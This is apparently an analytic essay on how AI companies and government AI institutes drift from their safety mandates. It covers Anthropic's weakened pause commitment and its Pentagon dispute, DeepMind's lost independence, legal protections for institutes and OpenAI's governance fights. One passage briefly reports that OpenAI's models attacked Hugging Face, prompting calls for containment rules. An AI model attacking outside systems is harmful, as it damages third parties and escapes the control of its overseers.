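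Few outsiders can check any of this. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access, then removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company explained that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate safety concern but also a commercial reason to withhold them.

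Anthropic then changed its position within about two weeks. In its S-1 of 26 October, it said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This is compatible with its statement on 9 November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, because that statement was about a single model and the later one was about where the company's research is heading. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of the change from an amendment to a financial document.

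Anthropic deserves credit for accepting an expectation as evidence, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Its promised next steps are more modest. It plans to record all critical development work, use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour, do ambitious security research and test its models' alignment more systematically. It also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

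The May 2025 policy also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration and required safeguards for it. It defined the threshold differently, so Anthropic may not have met it in November 2026. But if it had, and the safeguards had not been ready, the company would have had to stop. Anthropic dropped that obligation less than nine months before announcing that it had met the new threshold.

### The terms Anthropic refused

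Anthropic supplied AI to the US military under a contract worth up to $200 million. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the term. The company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion.

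OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. In early March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a supply-chain risk, and the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The government normally reserves this designation for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). The department relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

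| Law | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A procurement law, section 3252 | Federal district court in California | The judge blocked the designation in March 2026 and set it aside on 27 August |
| The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | The judges declined to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |

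The Californian judge, Rita Lin, held that the government had punished Anthropic mainly for criticising the government's views. The appeals court found that the government had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term. The majority accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions", but ruled that a developer that shapes its model's behaviour could deny the military use of the model, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would also have to choose between accepting Hegseth's demands and being labelled a security threat.

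Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The second designation was still in force in mid-October, when the company was considering its options, and appeals in both cases could take years. Winning would not by itself restore the business, because Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move to other systems by June, according to MeriTalk.

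The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, about 0.15% of the $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz estimates it had in October. But the company could not know in February how far the government would go. Semafor reported that the Pentagon wanted to stop all military suppliers from doing business with Anthropic, which could have driven away many more customers. Anthropic accepted that risk with three days' notice and a competitor ready to replace it.

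The two limits were not founding commitments, and they are narrower than they may sound. Amodei said he objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models are not reliable enough, which leaves room to agree later. Anthropic also published version 3.0 of its scaling policy on 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, so in one week it gave up its broadest safety promise and took a serious risk to keep two much more specific ones. Specific limits may be easier to keep because staff can tell at once when somebody asks the company to cross them, whereas no test could show Anthropic exactly when it had to pause.

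### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic has since done part of what it no longer promises to do. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026, the month of Anthropic's stock-market listing, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from letting in outside evaluators. The pause is evidence against that conclusion, since it commits only Anthropic.

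Anthropic's pause on general release could become the most expensive thing it has done for safety, but on 5 December the pause was less than a week old. A company that announces a pause between releases loses no revenue until it has a new model ready to sell and rivals are selling theirs. The pause is also narrower than the pause on training that Anthropic promised in 2023. METR's findings concern models that the company's own researchers use, often before the public sees them, and holding back a release does not slow that use.

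In its October roadmap, Anthropic promises a policy framework on how fast AI research should go, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### DeepMind's conditions

Google agreed to the ethics board in 2014 but has never published its members' names or any decision it made. In 2019 *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* described a confidential agreement that would put DeepMind's core technology under the board's control if DeepMind ever built general AI. That would have been a much stronger safeguard than anything in Anthropic's policy. But a secret board cannot reassure outsiders, who have no way of knowing whether it would have used its power.

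DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for legal independence. According to the *Wall Street Journal* (2021), one idea was to use a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because the founders thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis told staff that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of their work.

Google had financial reasons to refuse. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and Google had written off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Few owners would spend that much and then give up control. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still turn it down. Afterwards they depended on Google for money and chips, and Pfeffer and Salancik's theory would predict that Google would keep control.

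In April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would significantly accelerate progress. Faster progress is consistent with DeepMind's founding purpose of building general AI, and the company has kept applying AI to science and has given away predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. But the merger put the lab in charge of Google's main competitor to ChatGPT, which ended much of the separation from Google's business that the founders had tried to protect.

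The ban on military use lasted longer. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It let the project's contract expire and withdrew from bidding for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some required certifications. That was potentially a much larger sacrifice than Anthropic's $200 million.

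On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google could have kept a shorter list, as Anthropic did while also accepting the respectable argument for helping democratic armies. On the same day in July 2025, the Pentagon gave Google and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each.

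Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Google's new principles do not cancel that pledge, but it commits the people who signed it more than it restricts Google's products. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped back from day-to-day control of Google DeepMind, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). He had negotiated with Google for longer than the other founders, so the founder with the most experience of those negotiations is now less able to hold the company to what remains of the deal.

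Google DeepMind's equivalent of Anthropic's scaling policy is the Frontier Safety Framework. In May 2024 the company wrote that if a model neared a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that capability without safeguards. In the next version, published on the day Google dropped the weapons ban and a year before Anthropic's rewrite, the company added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols.

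In March 2025, the company also made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing a report on its safety. Sixty British politicians later accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. FutureSearch (2026) notes that the company lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon. That may well be right, but nobody has published an outside assessment like METR's to compare it with.

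### The six signs at both companies

| Sign | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| **Written mandate** | Clear drift: the promise to pause has gone | Clear drift: the ban on weapons and surveillance has gone, and the safety framework may depend on rivals |
| **Tasks and outputs** | Some drift: safety research and risk reports continue, but the company now pushes the frontier it once tried not to advance | Some drift: work on science and safety continues, but commercial products take a much larger place |
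| **Money and staff** | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Reporting line and appointments** | Continuity: founders still run the company | Clear drift: no independent board or legal autonomy, and Google reviews itself |
| **Partners and access** | Mixed: METR got deep access but could publish little of the best evidence, and Anthropic withheld a model from British testers | Mixed: government institutes test its models, but it published one safety report late |
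| **Conduct in a conflict** | Mostly good: it refused the Pentagon's terms and paused releases, but understated the acceleration in August | Good in 2018, weak since |

Anthropic has kept to its founding commitments somewhat better than Google DeepMind, mainly because of what it did in 2026. It also discloses more of its own failings, so comparing the two by counting known lapses would be unfair to it. But its lead on the written commitments is small, and it has hardly any lead on the central question of pausing.

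### Does a careful company have to stay at the frontier?

Both companies defend their choices by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI, so it is better for careful people to be among the leaders. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many companies can build such systems, the risk depends on how they train, test and restrain them. A leading company can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are affordable and speak to governments with authority. DeepMind's founders reasoned similarly when they sold the company to Google to get its computing power.

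There is evidence that this works. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first scaling policy. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. A small laboratory with old models would probably have had less influence. Safety research on the latest models also requires access to them, but developers can give outsiders access, as they have for the government institutes' tests.

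Critics reply that the argument can justify any retreat. A company can say of any commitment that keeping it would mean falling behind, and that falling behind would be worse for everyone. This reasoning can go wrong even if the company is honest. Suppose that its place at the frontier lowers the risk of disaster by 4 percentage points. Weakening a commitment would add 1 point of risk, while keeping it would bring a 30% chance of falling behind for good. Keeping it would then add 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of risk on average, so the company weakens it.

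Suppose the company faces the same choice four times. If it gives way every time, it adds 4 points of risk, which cancels the benefit of being at the frontier. If it holds firm every time, it has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of still being at the frontier, and the expected loss is 0.76 × 4, or about 3 points. Holding firm throughout is the better policy, even though giving way looked right when the first choice was considered alone. This is a good reason to make commitments in advance and not reopen them one at a time.

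With different numbers, the company should weaken its commitments. If each weakened commitment added only half a point, four of them would add 2 points, less than the 3 it would lose by holding firm. So the argument for staying at the frontier can be sound. But the company estimates all the numbers itself, and its staff and investors gain if it decides to carry on.

AI companies can justify retreating from a commitment by arguing that it gives them more influence over how AI is used. One sign that a company is sincere is that it has refused a retreat this argument would justify. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, even though a supplier has more say over how an army uses AI than a company the army has banned. Google passed a similar test in 2018, but later removed the rule that was being tested.

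Companies can also influence each other to be less careful. In 2024, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival was reckless. Google DeepMind added a comparable condition to its own framework in February 2025, and OpenAI did the same in April. Each company can therefore cite another's lapse as a reason to relax its own requirements, and all three could end up following the standard of the least careful.

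## What could hold a government institute to its mandate?

Companies drop commitments when keeping them would help a rival. A government institute has less to fear from rivals, but its minister can change its aims. Howard Lutnick gave the American institute a new mandate with only a press statement, and Peter Kyle removed bias from the British institute's remit with only a written statement to Parliament. Both had the authority because ministers had created the institutes.

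A legislature could make it harder to change an institute's mission. It could write the mandate into law, protect the institute's budget and its head's job, require it to publish, or keep it separate from officials who promote the industry. It could also let the institute demand access to developers' models, or share control of it with other countries. Governments have used most of these measures to regulate nuclear power, investigate transport accidents and run central banks, with mixed results.

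### A mandate in law

A minister who wants to abolish a task set by statute has to persuade a legislature, in public and usually over many months. This protects the written mandate when the government changes. It does less to prevent the other signs of drift, since a minister can leave the text alone and move the staff to different work.

The main drawback of fixing a mandate in law is that legislators can make mistakes, or make choices that become outdated. If a law in 2023 had required the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models later passed, an institute would still have to run them, though they now reveal little. Suppose ministers will want to change an institute's mandate four times in ten years. Three of the changes would each do 2 units of harm, and the fourth, a response to a new danger, would do 5 units of good. A law that blocks all four would prevent 6 units of harm but lose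 5 units of good, so it would barely be worth having. If the fourth change would do 8 units of good, the law would do more harm than good.

New dangers appear quickly in AI, so it is safer to fix the institute's purpose in law and leave the choice of tests to its staff. A statute passed after the institute has drifted may protect the drift, because it preserves whatever mandate the legislature writes into it.

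### Heads whom a minister cannot simply dismiss

A fixed term with dismissal only for cause (such as neglect of duty or misconduct) lets a director deliver bad news without losing the job. It guards against drift caused by appointments and against leaders who soften findings to please a patron.

Central banks offer the best evidence, because politicians often want low interest rates before an election and inflation gives some measure of whether they got them. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti examined central bank laws in 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They scored 16 legal features, including the governor's term, the rules for dismissal, the bank's objectives and the limits on lending to the government, and combined them into an index from 0 to 1. They also counted how often the governor actually changed.

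In industrial countries, inflation was lower where central banks had more legal independence. In developing countries, legal independence showed no such link, but inflation was higher where governors changed more often. Argentina's law gave its governor a four-year term, but by custom governors offered to resign when the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average. These are correlations, and high inflation can also lead to a governor's departure. Still, they suggest that a law protects an institution only where politicians are used to obeying it.

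Cukierman and colleagues considered turnover among central bank governors worrying above roughly one change every four or five years, because governors then tend to leave with each government. The British institute has changed directors twice in about three years, and the American one did so twice in 2026 alone, both well above that rate. But turnover is only a warning sign, since the British institute's research on loss of control grew under an interim director.

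A board is harder to take over than a single director. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with five-year terms, one of which ends each June. A president who takes office in January can normally fill one seat a year, so appointing a majority takes until the third June. But the president can immediately choose a new chair from among the members.

American law only weakly guarantees even this much protection. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Alvin Brown from the National Transportation Safety Board, although Congress had limited the grounds for removing members of both. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that Congress could not limit the president's grounds for removing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Courts could therefore strike down a similar limit for the head of an AI centre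 with enforcement powers.

Effective protection against dismissal also has a drawback, because a government may have to wait years to replace a director who is poor at the job or does not understand a new kind of model.

### Money for several years

A minister who cannot change an institute's mandate can still cut its budget. Multi-year funding from the legislature gives the minister fewer chances to do this and lets the institute hire specialists without worrying that it will have to dismiss them the next year. This guards against the pressure from funders that Pfeffer and Salancik described.

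Britain's conditional funding pledge of 2023 was a mild version of this. For fiscal year 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the American centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The British institute's £66 million a year is several times as much.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. AI developers could easily afford similar fees, and ministers would have less reason to treat the institute as a drain on public funds. But Congress still decides how much the commission may spend, and an institute funded by fees has a reason to want the industry to grow. Any guaranteed income also makes it harder for elected representatives to cut off an institute that has stopped being useful.

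### An agency that promoted what it regulated

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage a private nuclear industry and make sure that the industry's reactors were safe. The division that developed reactors controlled much of the money for safety research, and it gave priority to a new kind of reactor. In public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own researchers expressed doubts about the emergency cooling systems in ordinary reactors.

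In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. This kind of separation guards against drift in the reporting line, because the person who receives a worrying result no longer has to meet a target for new reactors.

Creating a separate nuclear safety regulator did not change everyone's attitudes. Many of its staff came from the old commission, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old commission's philosophy of promoting nuclear power still influenced their work. Later critics argued instead that a regulator responsible only for safety will be too cautious, because it is blamed for accidents but not for useful reactors that never get built. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to update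 its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Whether that corrected a mistake or began a new drift depends on how much caution nuclear power needs.

The British institute now shares a ministry with officials who promote AI, much as the old commission's safety staff did. Moving it out would remove that conflict of interest, but the institute might lose its direct route to the prime minister.

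### Investigators who publish but cannot punish

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. The department also ran the Federal Aviation Administration, whose rules and air traffic controllers the board often had to examine. In 1974 Congress passed an act making the board independent, reasoning that investigators cannot properly judge an agency they belong to.

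The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot fine anyone or write safety rules. It can demand records and examine wreckage, and it publishes its findings and recommendations. The transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department. Courts may not use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives manufacturers less reason to obstruct an investigation. By the board's own count, regulators and companies have adopted about four fifths of its recommendations.

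This combination is promising for an AI institute because it shows that a public body can have a legal right to evidence without becoming a regulator. A right to obtain models would make the staff less dependent on developers' goodwill. A duty to publish would prevent the institute from burying a finding that embarrassed a company or a minister, and would let rival developers learn something about each other's precautions.

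The comparison with a plane crash board is limited because the board investigates publicly known accidents after they happen, whereas an AI institute wants access to a secret product before anyone has been hurt. A full report on how to break a model's safeguards could also help attackers. The institute could publish how serious a fault is immediately and the method only after the developer has fixed it. Companies will probably still share less with a tester that must publish, and a legal right to access a model does not guarantee the developer's help in understanding it.

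### Control shared by several governments

If several states run an institute together, a newly elected government in one of them cannot rewrite its mandate alone. This guards against the kind of change the American institute went through in 2025, and it would give other countries more reason to believe the institute's results. However, decisions would be slow, since members may disagree about which dangers to test for, and some will object to sharing classified work.

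Shared control also works badly when one member provides much of the money. In 2002 the US, which provided more than a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, pushed to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, well before the end of his term. The US accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani said the real reason was his attempts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Member states removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. He had already been replaced when an international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation.

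### How four AI bodies compare

| Body | Legal basis | Power over models | Link with promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US centre** | Decision of the Commerce Department | None; voluntary agreements | Promotes adoption and American leadership itself |
| **UK institute** | Decision of ministers | None of its own; voluntary access | Shares the Cabinet Office with work on AI adoption |
| **South Korean institute** | Opened in 2024; in the country's AI law since January 2026 | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the law | The same ministry promotes the AI industry |
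| **EU AI Office** | Commission decision of January 2024, then the EU's AI Act | Can demand information, evaluate models, and have the Commission restrict them or fine their developers | Part of the Commission department that also promotes AI |

South Korea's law lists tasks for its institute, such as analysing risks and developing ways to evaluate them. But under the text that parliament passed, the science minister *may* run such an institute and does not have to, so a minister who lost interest could probably close it without breaking the law.

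The EU has gone much further. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect in August 2026, so it is too early to say how firmly officials will use it. Only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can change the AI Act, and they must act on a proposal from the Commission. But the AI Office has no protected head or separate budget, and the Act's safeguards would do little to stop a Commission that wanted to avoid conflict from leaving its powers unused.

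### The House draft on the American centre

In June 2026, members of the US House of Representatives proposed to establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The 16 June draft of their bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), contains few of the safeguards discussed above.

| Safeguard | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| **Mandate in law** | Yes, but it expires five years after enactment |
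| **Protected head** | No; the commerce secretary appoints the director, with no fixed term or limit on dismissal |
| **Funding for several years** | Authorises $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, which Congress would still have to appropriate |
| **Duty to publish** | Only for standards and guidelines; the director *may* publish evaluations |
| **Separation from promotion** | No; "continued leadership" for the US is one of three main activities |
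| **Power to obtain models** | No; developers would make voluntary agreements |
| **Control shared with other states** | No, though the centre could work with similar institutes outside "foreign adversary" countries |

The draft would also keep secret any information that developers provide, unless they agree to its release, and bar governments from using it to regulate them. This ban resembles the protection that the transport board's reports have in court, but the board has to report on what it finds. Under the draft, the centre could keep publishing much more about Chinese models than about American ones.

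Some provisions would help keep the centre to its mandate. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, without going through the commerce secretary, and would have a place in any White House process on AI policy. The secretary would have to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, goals and measures of success, which would make it easier for outsiders to see what resources the founding work received. The text also omits the current task of resisting foreign regulation, though a director could perhaps treat it as part of American leadership.

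If this draft had been law in January 2025, the administration could not have closed the centre without going back to Congress. Lutnick could still have dismissed the director, moved most of the staff to competition with China and kept every evaluation secret. The draft names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not loss of control or individual rights. It would therefore write into law something close to the narrower mandate of 2025, although the director could evaluate any other AI system considered relevant.

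The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. It then still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored it, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the draft's cap of 15 specially paid technical experts.

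Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also released a broader draft that month. It would give the centre a legal basis and set rules for frontier models, but it would also override many state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A narrower bill drawn from the same package, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July and would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Neither requirement would give the centre's director more job security. In August, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, one of the bill's supporters wanted the committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment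 language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

### Britain's argument over legal powers

The UK government expected from the start that its institute's findings would inform AI regulation. Before the institute dropped "safety" from its name, ministers promised to put it on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*), but they have done neither.

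Pressure to act grew in autumn 2026. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords asked in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. That month, the AI minister told the chair of a Commons committee that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration (Narayan, 2026). In October, the minister told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would look at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with loss of control and AI incident reporting.

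On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to that bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests, and impose sanctions if they refuse. It could apply to a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith opposes the clause and may be reading it as broadly as possible. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it mainly as a way to learn from AI security incidents, and adds that it would require secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. On either reading, the clause concerns the security of essential services and would not give the institute a protected mandate or a general right to see models before their release.

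In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs from three parties on the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models and the lack of a power to stop their deployment. They pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

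The campaign group ControlAI proposes making the institute an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety standards. That would give its findings force, but the same staff would have to persuade companies to explain their models and decide whether to punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious. It accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, but notes that safety standards and the science behind them are immature, and mentions interim powers for ministers as one option. Interim powers are easier to correct if they turn out badly, but they would leave the minister in charge, which does little to prevent drift.

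On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models before release. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, quotes his fear of a situation in which Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Officials also worry that the institute could lose its early access to American systems because of a new regulator.

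The fear is reasonable, but the evidence for it is modest. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. If the AI Act caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it affected about 4% of releases, and other European laws probably account for some of those. The figures also cover only public releases, and a company might react differently to a demand for an unreleased model.

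An institute that relies on voluntary access to models can lose it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished reviewing them, and that access returned after 17 days. A British right to obtain models would not have solved this, because the companies would have had to choose between British law and a request from their own government.

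Parliament does control what companies may sell in Britain, as Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, argued in reply to Reynolds. It could require a test before a model goes on sale there, and each developer would then decide whether access to the British market was worth the delay. Before copying the EU's legal powers over models, Britain can see how developers respond to them. If the AI Office uses its new powers to examine a leading model and the developer keeps releasing models in Europe as before, Reynolds's objection will be much weaker.

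## What could hold a company to a safety mission?

A legislature can protect a public institute from ministers, but a company's founders have to create their own protections using company and charity law, usually while asking investors for money.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and a majority of the votes can change almost any rule. AI companies have tried five ways to change this arrangement.

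| Device | Who holds the power | When it applies | Who can remove it | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit control** | The charity's directors, who usually choose their own successors | At any time | The charity's directors, if the state attorney general doesn't object | The attorney general, and occasionally a donor |
| **Capped returns** | Nobody has to act, because contracts limit what investors receive | Once investors have had their maximum | The company and its investors, by agreement | The parties to the contract |
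| **Public benefit corporation** | The company's own directors | Whenever profit and the public benefit conflict | In Delaware, the board and a majority of the votes | Shareholders with a large enough holding |
| **Special shares** | Whoever owns them | When the owner elects or removes directors | Those who can amend the charter, normally with the owner's consent | The owner |
| **Trust that owns special shares** | The trustees | As above | Whoever the trust agreement names | Whoever the trust agreement names |

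### What a cap on profits was worth

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A cap weakens the temptation to gamble, since investors gain nothing from profits beyond it, but it does little to restrain a company still far below the limit.

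In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the caps on investors' returns with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company. Whether the nonprofit lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. If the caps for all investors had added up to $1 trillion, a total payout of $500 billion would give the nonprofit nothing under the caps and $130 billion from its shares. A payout of $10 trillion would give it $9 trillion under the caps and $2.6 trillion from its shares. It would receive the same amount either way if the payout were about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit therefore exchanged a claim on enormous profits for a safer claim on ordinary ones, although a warrant will give it extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

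The swap also gave the foundation a financial interest in avoiding a long delay, because it now has more to give away when the share price rises.

### The form that xAI dropped

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation have to weigh profit, the stated public benefit, and the interests of people the company affects, as Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

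Public benefit corporation status mostly permits, rather than requires, directors to put safety ahead of profit. They can cite the company's stated purpose to justify turning down a profitable release, or shareholders' interests to justify approving it. Delaware law protects either decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and didn't do something that no sensible person would approve. Only shareholders, not people harmed by the product, can sue over how directors balance these interests. In a listed company, those shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, $2 million worth is about 22,500 shares. A pension fund could easily afford that, but most shareholders who sue want more money.

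Benefit corporation status is also easy to give up. Since 2020, a Delaware company has needed only a simple majority of votes to drop it, down from two thirds. Elon Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. By May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, xAI had dropped the status without announcing it. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025.

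xAI's owners dropped the form in private, and nobody outside the company noticed for over a year. This one case does not prove that the form is useless, but the form works best when another safeguard stops owners from doing this.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit had the strongest formal powers of any body in this field. Its board controlled the company, chose its own members and had no fiduciary duty to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

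On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Investors pressed the board to reverse the decision. By 20 November, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anybody who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed it too. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

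Nobody had legally overruled the board, but Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so the staff could have carried on elsewhere with much the same equipment. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

The OpenAI board made mistakes, so its failure to keep Altman out does not prove that no nonprofit board can control a successful AI company. It gave almost no reasons for firing him, had no permanent successor ready and told Microsoft only at the last moment. If it had published its evidence, it might have kept part of the staff. It is also unclear whether safety was a reason for the firing. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion and not out of concern about product safety, and that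 Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired him, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Sutskever testified in 2025 that during those days the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic. That would have come close to the offer in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a careful rival. But a merger would have needed OpenAI's employees, and the board had already lost their support.

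### The attorneys general step in

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. OpenAI is a Delaware charity with its headquarters in California, so it had to deal with both states' attorneys general, who protect charitable assets on the public's behalf. Delaware's review took more than a year, according to the state Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). During that time, OpenAI revised its plan so that the nonprofit would stay in control.

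On 28 October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection. Her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. He had signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI the day before. The main conditions were these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors.
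- On matters of safety and security, those directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit keeps its access to the company's models, research and employees.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it restricts the nonprofit's governance rights, and its directors must report to them regularly.

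The second condition, which JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* also lists, is stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations. Anthropic's directors must balance safety against profit, while OpenAI's are supposed to ignore profit when they decide a safety question. OpenAI's directors may first have to agree on whether a question is about safety. A dispute over whether to test a model for another month clearly is, but a decision to give safety researchers fewer chips may look like ordinary budgeting.

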